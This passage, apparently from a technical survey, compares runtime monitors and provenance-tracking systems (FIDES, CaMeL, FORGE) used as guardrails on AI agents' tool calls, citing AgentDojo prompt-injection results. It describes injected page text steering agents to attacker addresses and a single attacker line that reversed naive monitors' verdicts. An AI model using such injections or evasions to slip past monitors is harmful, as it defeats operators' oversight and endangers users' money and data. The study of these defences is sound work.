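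*Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2026) describes the method Reelay uses for such rules. When an approval arrives, the monitor marks the future times at which it will still be valid. An approval at minute 40 marks minutes 40 to 100, and another at minute 70 extends the marked period to minute 130. For a deletion at minute 120, the monitor only checks whether that minute is marked. Overlapping periods merge, so frequent approvals need less space than scattered ones.

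Ulus timed this method on traces of a million steps, using a 3.80 GHz Intel Xeon W-2235 processor. The table gives total times in seconds for upper time limits of 6, 60 and 600 steps.

| Rule | MonPoly | Reelay | Aerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p since[1,u] q`, with q often true | 3.5 / 6.5 / 36.8 | 0.37 / 0.37 / 0.37 | 2.5 / 22.7 / 401.8 |
| `once[u,u] q`, with q often true | 3.0 / 4.2 / 15.3 | 0.39 / 1.3 / 10.5 | 2.5 / 21.0 / 294.0 |

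In the first row, MonPoly slows down because it stores every occurrence of q in the window, while Reelay merges the marked periods. Ulus designed the second row as a worst case for Reelay. The rule checks whether q was true exactly u steps ago, and if q is true at every other step, no marked periods touch, so Reelay can't merge them. Aerial becomes much slower in both rows because it effectively treats each time unit in the interval separately. Its speed depends little on the event rate, but the tradeoff is that it depends strongly on the length of the time limit.

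*Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, by Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, mentions a method whose size does not depend on the input. But the method first rewrites the formula, and the rewritten formula can be larger than any fixed tower of exponentials in the original's length.

None of these methods can make R4's memory use independent of the event rate in every case, because more approvals per hour can mean more distinct records to store.

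### Published speeds

The two papers by Ulus report tests on the same model of processor, with traces of about a million events. The tests cover 30 timed rules without data values and 12 rules with data values, six of which have time limits.

| Monitor | Rules | Microseconds per event |
|---|---|---|
| Reelay | Without data | 0.23 to 0.84 |
| MonPoly | Without data | 4.8 to 9.6 |
| Aerial | Without data | 2.9 to 363 |
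| Reelay | With data | 1.0 to 15.1 |
| DejaVu | With data | 3.8 to 99.2, with two rules unfinished |

The monitors processed these traces as fast as they could. At 10 microseconds per event, a monitor can handle 100,000 events per second. Reelay is written in C++ and MonPoly in OCaml, which explains part of the gap between them. Ulus developed Reelay.

Running many rules does not have to multiply the monitoring time. In *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, Demir and Ulus (2026) evaluated 30 rules without data values on a trace of a million steps, using an Intel Core i7-10750H. Thirty separate Reelay monitors took 9.34 seconds in total. Thirty separate copies of their new monitor, LoomRV, took 4.42 seconds, and a single copy that shared common subformulas took 0.80 seconds. Much of the improvement from sharing came from reading the JSON trace once instead of thirty times. With a binary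 format that is faster to read, sharing reduced LoomRV's time only from 1.58 to 0.71 seconds. A team with many guardrail rules should therefore parse each tool call once and pass the result to all of them, even if the rules share no subformulas.

In their paper on aggregations, such as sums and counts, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues compared their extension of MonPoly with PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, and STREAM, a research system for queries over data streams. They found that the monitor's performance was competitive and that their logic was better suited to expressing the policies. Speed alone is therefore a weak basis for choosing between a monitor and a database. At one call per second, a team that already keeps its transfers in a database could probably check R1 with an SQL query and an index on account and time.

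### What this means for agents

MonPoly's slowest run in Ulus's tests took 37 seconds to process a million events. An agent making one call per second would need more than 11 days to produce that many. The slowest DejaVu run that finished took 99 microseconds per event, so checking ten calls would take about a millisecond. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested took roughly 10 to 25 seconds per run, presumably spending most of it waiting for the language model.

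These benchmarks do not come from agents, and none of the rules in Ulus's papers sums tens of thousands of rows, so the row counts are a better guide for R1. At one transfer per second, each check takes less than 10 milliseconds, even with recomputation. For a single agent, it makes sense to choose a monitor for its correctness and the rules it can express, and to worry about speed only if a test shows a problem.

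A fleet of a thousand agents that each make one transfer per second produces 86.4 million rows in 24 hours, or 8.6 GB at 100 bytes per row. Recomputing the totals at every transfer would be impractical at this scale. If ten monitors kept running totals and split the accounts evenly, each would store 0.86 GB and handle 100 transfers per second, which an ordinary server could easily do.

State is harder to manage when several gateways share it. If ten gateways can move money out of account A, they need a common total to enforce R1. Sending all of A's transfers to one monitor keeps the total exact but adds a network round trip to each call, which can take longer than the check itself. Giving each gateway a fixed allowance of 500 avoids the round trip, but a gateway would then refuse a payment of 600 even if the others had spent nothing.

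The monitor must also keep its tables across a restart. If it restarts with empty tables, it has no record of the day's transfers and would let every account send another 5,000. Schneider and colleagues periodically save MonPoly's state so their system can recover from failures, and they describe doing this efficiently as a particular challenge.

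## Choosing a monitoring tool

MonPoly is the best starting point for a guardrail with rules like R1 to R4. It can express all four if the trace records where addresses came from. Its development version also includes VeriMon as a verified second engine. Most other monitors can express R4, which matches a record and checks a time limit, but few can express R1, which also sums amounts per account over a sliding window. A team with only one or two such rules may not need a monitor, because a database or a key-value store can often enforce them.

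### MonPoly and VeriMon

MonPoly needs a signature file that declares the predicates and their types, a file with the violation formula, and a log. For R4, these could be:

```
approve(string)
delete(string)

delete(r) AND NOT ONCE[0,60m] approve(r)

@2400 approve (r7)
@7200 delete (r7)
```

The log's times are in seconds, so the approval comes at minute 40 and the deletion at minute 120. MonPoly reports the timestamp, the time point and the record r7. Without a named log file, MonPoly reads events from standard input, so a gateway can send it events as they happen.

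When MonPoly checks for violations, it prints nothing for time points without one. In the example in Basin and colleagues' description of the tool, five time points produce one line of output, for the one violation. A gateway that uses MonPoly as a live guardrail therefore can't distinguish "no violation" from "not finished yet". One solution is to monitor the permission instead, with `delete(r) AND ONCE[0,60m] approve(r)`. The gateway then runs the deletion of r7 only if r7 appears in the output, so a crashed monitor blocks deletions instead of allowing them.

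There is some precedent for using MonPoly to block actions. Kekatos and colleagues describe Maris, which calls MonPoly from inside an agent's runtime to enforce privacy policies. They evaluated it on three applications, with 20 synthetic queries each. The largest use of MonPoly was offline. Basin and colleagues report in their retrospective that, at Google, researchers checked two years of logs from about 35,000 computers against access policies. The logs held 26 billion events, and checking them took 1,000 machines between 2 and 12 hours.

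Maintenance is a weaker point. The newest package on MonPoly's download page is version 1.1.10, from 25 November 2020. The project page calls the tool a prototype and directs developers to a separate repository. According to Furrer's seminar slides, the development version can match strings against patterns, which the original version could not do. A rule about recipients outside firm.example needs pattern matching, unless the software that writes the trace does it. Kekatos and colleagues used a development build whose version string contains no number, so they recorded the Docker image's identifier. A deployer should do the same, or a later update could change verdicts without anyone knowing which version produced the old ones.

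VeriMon began as a response to errors in MonPoly. Basin and colleagues had found and fixed several over the years and wanted a simpler monitor with a proof of correctness. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) verified a simplified variant of MonPoly's algorithm. *VeriMon* (Basin, Dardinier and colleagues) describes how the tool developed from that work, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

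VeriMon's proof covers the monitoring algorithm, including sums and counts, but not the code that reads formulas and logs, which VeriMon takes from MonPoly. The proof also assumes that the formal definition of MFOTL captures what its designers meant. VeriMon is often slower than MonPoly, partly because it never modifies a table in place. This rarely matters at the rate an agent makes calls, so a deployer could run VeriMon live. Another option is to run MonPoly live and use VeriMon for testing. In the build that Kekatos and colleagues used, the command-line option `-verified` switches from MonPoly to VeriMon.

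VeriMon also accepts recursive definitions, in which a predicate refers to its own earlier values. These could help with R3 if an address passes from a page into a note and then into an email. StaticMon, from the same group, also supports recursion and compiles each formula into its own C++ program. It is faster than MonPoly and VeriMon on many benchmarks, but every rule change requires recompiling.

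### DejaVu and Reelay

DejaVu and Reelay store sets of values as decision diagrams, which can represent "every record except r7". An author can therefore give them R4 as a policy instead of a violation:

`forall r. (delete(r) implies once[0,60] approve(r))`

DejaVu needs its timed extension to check the one-hour limit. Reelay has time limits built in but supports only rules about the past. Ulus argues that a verdict on a rule about the future comes too late for a system that has to act immediately, as a guardrail does.

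Neither tool can express R1, because the diagrams do not support sums. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* notes that DejaVu's diagrams are efficient for testing whether two values are equal but not whether one is smaller. If a rule concerns transfers above 500, the software that writes the trace should therefore make the comparison and log a separate `large_transfer` event.

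R2 needs a count, but a small count can be replaced by a list of different emails. If each email has an identifier, the violation formula is

`email(i) and once[0,10) email(j) and once[0,10) email(k) and once[0,10) email(l)`

with six more conditions to ensure that i, j, k and l are all different. It is true when the pending email is at least the fourth in ten minutes. This works in any monitor with variables and time limits, but only for small limits. A limit of 50 emails would need 51 variables and 1,275 conditions.

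### When events arrive late

MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu all expect events in order. If one gateway handles every call and writes the trace itself, the order is usually right. Events can arrive out of order when approvals come from a separate ticketing system, or when several gateways send events to one monitor.

*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time, explains which conclusions a late event can overturn. Once a monitor has found an approval, a late event can't invalidate that finding, but it can change conclusions that depend on an absence or a count. R4 reports a violation when it finds no approval, so a late approval can show that the violation never happened. In R1, a late transfer can show that the monitor should have blocked a payment it allowed.

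Clock errors can also make the order of events uncertain. If the approval system's clock may be off by up to two seconds and the gateway's by up to one, their timestamps show which event came first only when they differ by more than three seconds.

The simplest remedy for out-of-order events is to hold them briefly in a buffer and sort them before they reach the monitor. *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems* (2020) puts existing monitors behind an input stage that accepts out-of-order events from several sources and needs only a coarse shared clock. But every call has to wait for as long as the buffer holds events.

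TimelyMon avoids the buffer by processing events in any order, as long as each carries its correct position and timestamp. It accepts formulas similar to MonPoly's but has no sums or counts. Reese, Castro G. Silva and Traytel show in *TimelyMon* that it can report some matches before earlier events have arrived. This doesn't help with R4, because TimelyMon evaluates `and not` only once it has all the data it needs for the negated part. If an approval could still arrive, the monitor has to wait, just as it would with the buffer. TimelyMon can also spread its work over several processor cores. On one benchmark with delayed events, using two workers instead of one cut the running time by almost 40%. With one worker and ordered events, it scaled worse with trace length than MonPoly but better than VeriMon.

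POLÍMON is designed to handle events that may never arrive. Each component numbers its events, so the monitor can detect when one is missing. In *POLÍMON*, Klaedtke (2024) gives the example of a rule that an agent (here a ticket seller) must wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another ticket. Event 4 is delayed, and event 5 shows that one seller, Bob, has issued two tickets 88 milliseconds apart. POLÍMON reports this violation at once, because nothing in event 4 could change it. It waits for event 4 before judging another seller Charlie's ticket in event 3. Event 4 is another ticket from Charlie, issued 12 milliseconds later, so Charlie also broke the rule.

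In POLÍMON's notation, with times in minutes, R4 would look roughly like this:

`FREEZE r[record]. delete(r) IMPLIES (TRUE SINCE[0,60] approve(r))`

`FREEZE` copies the record from the current event into the variable r. This is weaker than a full quantifier, because it can only pick up values from an event and can't test whether some manager exists. The language also has no sums, so it can't express R1. If a gap in the trace could contain the missing approval, POLÍMON gives no verdict, and the guardrail must either hold the call or refuse it. POLÍMON isn't open source, but NEC, where Klaedtke developed it, licenses the source code free of charge for nonprofit use.

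### Slicing tools and stream languages

MarQ and JavaMOP build on the per-record slicing described earlier. A MarQ rule is an automaton with variables, and MarQ runs a copy for each value of the quantified data. For R4, each record's automaton would store the time of the latest approval and compare it with the deletion time. For a spending cap, each account's automaton could keep a running total in a variable. This works for "at most 5,000 per session", but R1's total has to shrink as old transfers expire. The automaton would have to remember each transfer until then, and a fixed set of variables can't hold an unlimited number of transfers.

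JavaMOP is part of the MOP framework, which handles data by slicing the trace, as Klaedtke notes. It attaches monitors to method calls in Java programs, so it suits an agent whose tools are written in Java. An agent in another language would need extra code to connect it to JavaMOP.

In RTLola and TeSSLa, the rule's author instead writes equations that define new streams of values from the input streams. R1 fits this style well. One stream holds each account's transfers, another holds their sum over the last 24 hours, and an alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 5,000. R4 fits less well, because the rule's author has to keep track of which records have approvals and when each approval expires. Kekatos and colleagues chose MonPoly partly because they consider the stream languages strong on numerical computation but weaker at matching arbitrary strings, such as payees or recipients, across events.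 In earlier work on networked devices, they ran MonPoly and RTLola side by side.

The table compares the tools on the two rules.

| Tool | R4: matching record within an hour | R1: sum per account over 24 hours | Late events | Other considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | Yes | Yes | No | Last packaged release in 2020; newer development version |
| VeriMon | Yes | Yes | No | Machine-checked algorithm, often slower |
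| DejaVu | With its timed extension | No | No | Uses a different method from MonPoly, so useful for cross-checks |
| Reelay | Yes | No | No | Fast; rules about the past only |
| TimelyMon | Yes | No | Yes | Can use several processor cores |
| POLÍMON | Yes | No | Yes, including missing ones | Not open source |
| MarQ | With stored timestamps | Only totals that never expire | No | Rules are automata instead of formulas |
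| RTLola | Awkward | Yes | No | Strong on arithmetic |
| TeSSLa | Awkward | Yes | Only between streams | Each stream must be in order |

### Explanations and proofs

MonPoly's report for R4 gives the record but doesn't show whether the approval had expired or never existed. When Basin and colleagues monitored the Internet Computer, a distributed platform with over 1,200 nodes, they learned that its engineers valued detailed information about violations because it helped them find the cause faster.

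WhyMon, another first-order monitor, gives a proof tree with each verdict. For the deletion at minute 120, the tree would show that the deletion occurred and that r7 had not been approved in the preceding hour. A separate, formally verified program can check the tree, so a reviewer does not need to trust the monitor. The explanation still depends on a complete trace, and an approval recorded late would invalidate it.

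Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four kinds of guarantee that people tend to run together when they call a system formally correct:

- Specification: the rule has a precise meaning.
- Evaluation: the algorithm computes that meaning correctly.
- Certificate: someone can check a single verdict independently.
- Correspondence: the trace describes what really happened.

VeriMon's proof concerns evaluation and WhyMon's trees are certificates. No monitor can guarantee correspondence, which depends on the software that writes the trace.

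### What four matching verdicts establish

Kekatos and colleagues cross-checked MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and a reference monitor on STAC's 483 attack chains, using the rule that a risky action requires an earlier approval in the same chain. All four flagged the same 347 chains, which is also evidence about evaluation.

Because the engines agree, a programming error in one of them is unlikely to have produced the result. DejaVu's agreement is the strongest evidence, since a separate group developed it and it computes with decision diagrams instead of tables. VeriMon has a correctness proof, but it shares MonPoly's code for reading formulas and logs, so an error in that code could affect both.

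However, the test was easy. The log had only 357 time points, and the monitors flagged 347 of them. A broken monitor that ignored approvals and flagged every risky action would have differed from the correct ones on at most ten time points. The rule also had no time limit and no sum, so the agreement doesn't show how the engines handle R1 or the one-hour limit in R4.

All four monitors also read the same log, which one program had produced from the recorded tool calls. If that program had misclassified a tool, all four would have reached the same wrong verdict. The "ack" mistake that Kekatos and colleagues found in their AgentDojo data is of this kind, and adding more monitors would not have exposed it. Agreement between monitors also doesn't show how many real attacks such a rule would stop.

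In a harder test, Reese and colleagues compared TimelyMon with MonPoly and VeriMon on generated traces of up to 500 time points with 1,000 events each. The formulas combined several events through shared values and time limits, and the verdicts never differed. Basin and colleagues ran MonPoly and VeriMon on random inputs and found several previously unknown errors in MonPoly. A deployer can run the same kind of test on their own rules. For rules with sums, VeriMon is the obvious second tool for the comparison, since DejaVu, Reelay and TimelyMon can't run them.

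### Using a database or a counter instead

If completed transfers are already in a database, R1 takes one query. For the pending transfer of 2,000 at minute 30, it would be:

```sql
SELECT COALESCE(SUM(amount), 0) + 2000 > 5000
FROM transfers
WHERE account = 'A' AND status = 'completed'
  AND minute > 30 - 1440;
```

The query finds 4,000 in completed transfers and returns true, so the guardrail blocks the call. SQL keeps duplicate rows, so equal transfers add up correctly without identifiers. `COALESCE` handles accounts with no recent transfers, whose sum in SQL is NULL rather than zero. Without it, the comparison would also return NULL, which most programs would treat as "no violation", so a first transfer of any size would pass.

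A database also keeps its records after a restart. But two calls that arrive together can both read a total of 4,000 before either transfer completes. The guardrail therefore has to check the limit and reserve the amount in one transaction, and include reserved amounts in the total.

R4 is even simpler with a key-value store, which holds values under names and can delete them after a set time. An approval creates the key `approved:r7` with a lifetime of one hour, and a deletion may run only if the key exists. Revoking the approval deletes the key. For single-use approvals, the guardrail checks and deletes the key in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous calls can't both use the same approval.

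An expiring counter is less suitable for R1 because it resets all at once, which gives a fixed window. Many key-value stores can also discard keys when memory runs low. This is safe for R4, since a lost approval only blocks a deletion, but a lost spending counter would let the agent spend the full limit again.

Replaying old traces is harder with expiring keys than with a monitor. A monitor reads the time from each event, so a team can run a new rule on last month's trace and see what it would have blocked. Keys expire by the store's own clock, so replaying a month of events in a minute would leave every approval valid. A team that wants to test its rules this way should store the approval time as a value and compare it with the time of the call.

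A hand-written counter or lookup is enough for a rule that needs one key or one total and serves one application. R2 and R4 often qualify, and so does R1 if its transfers are already in a database. Hand-written code is less attractive for rules that combine conditions, such as a rule that requires approvals from two managers and lets either manager revoke them.

### Event engines and Datalog

Complex event processing engines run continuous queries over streams of events, such as stock prices or sensor readings. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (Hallé, 2017) describes most of them as built for sliding windows, sums and averages, and simple sequences, which makes R1 and R2 easy for them. Rules that relate events over an unlimited period are harder, because combining two streams requires some limit on how far apart the events can be. R3 has no such limit, so the rule's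 author would have to maintain a separate table of untrusted addresses and check each email against it.

Delivery guarantees also affect the choice of tool. Hallé explains that some systems may lose events, while others deliver every event but may deliver some twice. R1 becomes too lenient if a transfer is lost and too strict if one is duplicated. Duplicates are easier to fix, because the query can ignore any call whose identifier it has already counted.

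Datalog is a logic language for databases in which rules derive new facts from existing ones. R4 takes two rules:

```
recent(R,T) :- delete(R,T), approve(R,S), S <= T, T - S <= 60.
violation(R,T) :- delete(R,T), not recent(R,T).
```

The first rule derives `recent` for a deletion at time T if the same record was approved at a time S no more than 60 minutes earlier. The second rule reports deletions without such an approval. Datalog's main strength is recursion, so it can follow an address through any number of copies, which would help with R3. Sums are an extension that not every engine supports. Datalog treats times as ordinary numbers, so nothing in the language indicates that an approval becomes irrelevant after an hour. Someone has to delete old facts, or memory use grows with the trace. MonPoly uses the interval in the formula to determine when it can discard them.

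### A decision procedure

1. Sort the rules with the earlier checklist. Give per-call rules to a policy engine such as Cedar. For finite-state rules, use a propositional monitor. LoomRV suits large sets of them, although Demir and Ulus fix the set of rules before monitoring starts, so adding one means rebuilding the monitor.
2. For the rest, check whether a database query or an expiring key would do. If there are only one or two rules, in one application, use it and write tests for the edge cases.
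3. If events can arrive late, try to route them all through one ordered log. If that is impossible, put a buffer in front of the monitor. Consider TimelyMon or POLÍMON only if no rule needs a sum or a large count.
4. If any rule needs a sum, a large count or a grouping, choose MonPoly. Choose VeriMon if correctness matters more than speed. If the rules are mostly arithmetic on numerical streams and hardly match strings, try RTLola or TeSSLa.
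5. If no rule needs a sum and speed matters, measure Reelay on a realistic trace.
6. If reviewers must be able to verify individual verdicts, try WhyMon on the actual rules. If the guardrail must also cause actions, such as sending an overdue notification, look at enforcement tools such as WhyEnf instead of a monitor.
7. Before committing, write the two hardest rules in the chosen tool and run them on a second engine with the same traces. Include an event at the exact edge of each window, a total at the exact limit and an account with no history.

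## Tracking where an argument came from

R3, which forbids emails to an address that the agent learned from an untrusted page, is the hardest of the four rules because no event records where the agent learned an address. In the running trace, a page containing x@outside.example reaches the model at minute 0, and the model issues a tool call to email that address at minute 35. The model may have copied the address from the page, taken it from the user's message, or combined a name from one place with a domain from another, and the trace doesn't show which. Tools and gateways already report the amounts, record names and times needed for R1, R2 and R4, but someone has to build the record of provenance, meaning which source each value came from, needed for R3.

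There are three ways to track where an argument came from. A monitor can compare the argument with values in earlier results. The software around the model can label data and carry the labels along with the data. The software can also record which events may have influenced a call and query that record.

### Comparing the address with earlier results

The simplest monitor looks for the recipient in what the agent has already read. It can forbid addresses that appeared in untrusted text:

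`email(r) and once page_value(r)`

Or it can allow only addresses that came from a trusted source:

`email(r) and not once trusted_value(r)`

`page_value(r)` means that address r appeared on an untrusted page, and `trusted_value(r)` means that r came from a contact lookup or the user's message. MonPoly accepts both violation formulas, but they produce different errors.

| Recipient of the email | R3 | Forbidding page values | Allowing only trusted values |
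|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the page | violation | violation | violation |
| On the page as "x at outside dot example" | violation | missed | violation |
| Returned by a contact lookup, but also listed on the page | fine | false alarm | fine |
| Guessed by the agent from the firm's naming pattern | fine | fine | false alarm |

An email address has to be exact to work, so the call always contains the real address, and an attacker can disguise it only on the page. A disguised address defeats the first formula, because the software that extracts addresses from pages would have to recognise every disguise. The second formula doesn't depend on how the page spells the address.

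The first formula also lets outsiders obstruct the agent. A page that lists the whole firm's addresses would stop the agent from emailing anyone at the firm. Adding `and not once trusted_value(r)` removes these false alarms, but the formula still misses disguised addresses. Allowing only trusted values is therefore the better default for a guardrail, as long as the user can approve exceptions. The monitor also doesn't have to store every address on every untrusted page.

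R3 blocks some legitimate emails even when the provenance record is accurate. For example, it forbids the agent from writing to the address on a supplier's contact page, even if the user asked it to.

### Payees and recipients on AgentDojo

Kekatos and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o to test two rules that allow only trusted values. Their generic rules had flagged every transfer and email because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals. The payee rule flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in structured account data. The recipient rule flags an email only if the address never appeared in a contact, participant or sender field of an earlier tool result.

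For each rule, the table gives the share of successful attacks it flagged and its benign firing rate, which is the share of harmless runs with at least one violation. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Suite | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any transfer | 79.2% (75.7–82.3) | 44.0% (26.7–62.9) |
| Banking | Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% (66.1–73.6) | 24.0% (11.5–43.4) |
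| Workspace | Any email | 42.5% (38.3–46.8) | 15.2% (7.6–28.2) |
| Workspace | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% (35.1–43.5) | 10.9% (4.7–23.0) |

In banking, the payee condition removed 5 of 11 false alarms and lost 53 of 456 detected attacks. In workspace, the recipient condition removed 2 of 7 false alarms and lost 17 of 220 detected attacks. In both suites, the condition removed a much larger share of the false alarms than of the detections. However, the false alarm figures come from only 25 harmless runs in banking and 46 in workspace, while the attack figures come from 576 and 518 runs.

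Kekatos and colleagues also pooled harmless runs from all the models in AgentDojo's archive. The payee condition removed 75 false alarms in 700 runs, and the recipient condition removed 37 in 1,376. They report that these reductions are statistically significant, but each new rule is the generic rule with one more condition, so it could not have added any alarms.

A benign firing rate of 24% is still too high for a guardrail that blocks calls without asking anyone. The rule cannot distinguish a first payment to a new supplier from a payment to a thief. It also misses any attack that sends money to an existing payee.

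### Protecting the record itself

A list of trusted values is reliable only if the software that decides what goes on it is reliable. Kekatos and colleagues showed that untrusted content can corrupt a naive provenance record, because their rules trusted any text that looked like structured data. They added one line of attacker-controlled text to each run that the rules had flagged. The most effective versions of this line reversed the verdict in 94.0% of 403 banking runs and 99.0% of 203 workspace runs. The test replayed recorded runs, so it measured the line's effect only on the monitor, not on a model.

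Their remedy was to trust a value only if it came back in response to a lookup that the agent had issued. With call identifiers, the payee rule becomes:

`transfer(p) and not once exists c. (result(c, p) and once lookup(c))`

Here `lookup(c)` records that the agent made call c to a trusted account tool, and `result(c, p)` records that the tool's response to that call contained payee p. The gateway writes both events itself, so text inside an email cannot create them. Kekatos and colleagues' formula requires the result to come directly after the lookup, but matching the two by call identifier also works when other events come between them.

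With this change, none of the tested lines reversed a verdict. The rules flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before, so a test without an attacker would have shown no difference between the sound rule and the naive one. The Dogwood rule that ties a transfer's destination to a lookup's output uses the same idea.

Tracing an argument to a lookup does not help if the agent can change what the lookup returns. For example, an agent that can add contacts could save an address from a page and then look it up. Kekatos and colleagues propose requiring that a trusted contact existed before the session began, but AgentDojo's traces lack the fields needed to test this. The agent's own notes pose the same risk, so a tool that reads them should not count as a trusted lookup.

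### Labels that travel with the data

Software can label each piece of data when it arrives instead of searching for values later. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) use two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. Data computed from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. Joining a trusted "x@" to an untrusted "outside.example" gives an untrusted address, so assembling the address from parts does not hide its origin.

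Language models complicate this because nobody can reliably tell which part of the input shaped the output. The cautious solution is to give the output the combined label of everything in the model's context. But then everything the office agent writes after minute 0 is labeled untrusted, and the guardrail would also block the legitimate email to b@firm.example at minute 25. This amounts to the crude version of R3, "no email after the agent has opened any untrusted page".

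Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work. On the running trace, it would work as follows:

1. The page arrives at minute 0. FIDES stores its text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, such as `#read_page_0`.
2. The contact lookup at minute 6 returns b@firm.example. This result is trusted, so the model sees the address itself.
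3. At minute 25, the model emails b@firm.example and can put `#read_page_0` in the body. FIDES inserts the page's text just before the call. The policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted body, so the email goes out.
4. To use an address from the page, the planning model has to ask a separate model, which has no tools, to extract it. FIDES stores the answer in another untrusted variable. At minute 35, the policy refuses an email with that variable as its recipient.

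With labels, R3 becomes a per-call rule, "the recipient must be trusted". The label carries the history, so the monitor doesn't have to search for it.

For some tasks, such as carrying out the jobs on a user's to-do list, the planning model has to read the data. FIDES lets it open the variable, but the model's context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks later consequential calls. A narrower option is to let the separate model answer only yes or no, for example to whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can influence that answer, but one bit cannot carry new instructions, so a policy may accept it. Costa and colleagues did not test this option on AgentDojo.

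### What labels cost

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary GPT-4o agent with no policy checks, and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. AgentDojo's own scorer recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and found that none was real. The labels favoured FIDES, however, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore shows that FIDES enforces its labels, but a deployer has to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from.

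The cost was that the agent completed fewer tasks, even when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent, with GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each suite, fell from about 82% for the unprotected agent to 52% for FIDES. Some of this loss is intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other losses come from the model's mistakes with variables, and stronger models make fewer of them. In the travel suite, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model and 41% with GPT-4o, both from 2024.

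CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from data more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a Python policy function checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

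In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan reads a channel's messages, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message. The address comes from untrusted text, so a policy like R3 refuses the call. An attacker could have posted a false address for Bob, but the policy also blocks the call when the address is genuine.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, and their extension of it, which checks the plan before any tool runs, completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 harmless tasks, and on another 22 both ran plans that did not do what the user wanted. The researchers expect stronger planning models to produce fewer of these incorrect plans. Better planning would not help with a task whose only possible recipient comes from untrusted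 text.

Checking a plan early saves the work of running it, but some facts, such as who may read a file, are not available yet. The extension treats any value whose source is uncertain as untrusted, and it could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. Another obstacle, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), is that even restricted Python keeps features, such as dynamic typing and exceptions, that make programs hard to analyse before they run.

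A CaMeL plan also cannot change in response to what a tool returns, whereas a FIDES planner can open a variable and accept the restrictions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that such defences reduce the number of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30%. But they argue this comparison is unfair, because products without such defences often ask a person before every consequential call. They therefore counted the tasks an agent completed without any approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own version of FIDES, which tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can plan around them, reached 59.1%. By this measure, labels save work for a firm that would otherwise review every email, but a firm that reviews nothing would still complete fewer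 tasks with them.

### Recording what could have influenced a call

CaMeL and FIDES require the deployer to rebuild the agent around them. A monitor outside the agent can instead record which events each call may depend on. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends linking sources, arguments, outputs and later uses in a single chain.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, build such a record in FORGE, which an earlier version of the work called PCAS. FORGE keeps a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow from one event to another means that the second may depend on the first. A model's message depends on everything in the history that the model received, and a tool's result depends on the message that requested it. Before a call runs, FORGE evaluates rules in Datalog over the graph. Adapted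 to R3, the rules look like this:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
anchored(R) :- user_request(Q), contains(Q, R).
anchored(R) :- known_contact(R).
deny(A) :- email(A, R), tainted(A), not anchored(R).
```

The first two rules mark every event that untrusted content may have influenced, through any number of steps. The next two accept an address if it appears in the user's request or in a contact list that the operator maintains. The last rule blocks an email if untrusted content may have influenced it and neither source contains the recipient's address.

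In the running trace, the page from minute 0 stays in the model's history, so both emails are tainted. The email at minute 25 passes because b@firm.example is in the contact list. The email at minute 35 fails because x@outside.example is in neither source.

The check still depends on comparing values, but the graph limits when the comparison applies, so an agent that has read nothing untrusted may send email to any address. This matters most when several agents work at once. If one agent reads the page and another then sends an email without having received anything from the first, the graph contains no path between them. A monitor that used only the order of events would treat the page as a possible influence on the email.

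Palumbo and colleagues needed several more rules to make this approach safe. One blocks a tainted call with an empty recipient field, which would otherwise pass because there is no address to check. Another requires the user's original request to ask for the kind of action the agent is taking, such as a deletion. The hardest case was a request like "delete the largest file". The right file name and the wrong ones all come from the same listing, so provenance cannot distinguish them. FORGE instead finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the one in the call. At first, the agent could still delete that file, read the listing again, and then delete the next largest. A further rule now blocks the call if any listing in the history has a different largest file.

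### Results for dependency graphs

Palumbo and colleagues compared policies on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, in five rounds of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. The configurations below also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

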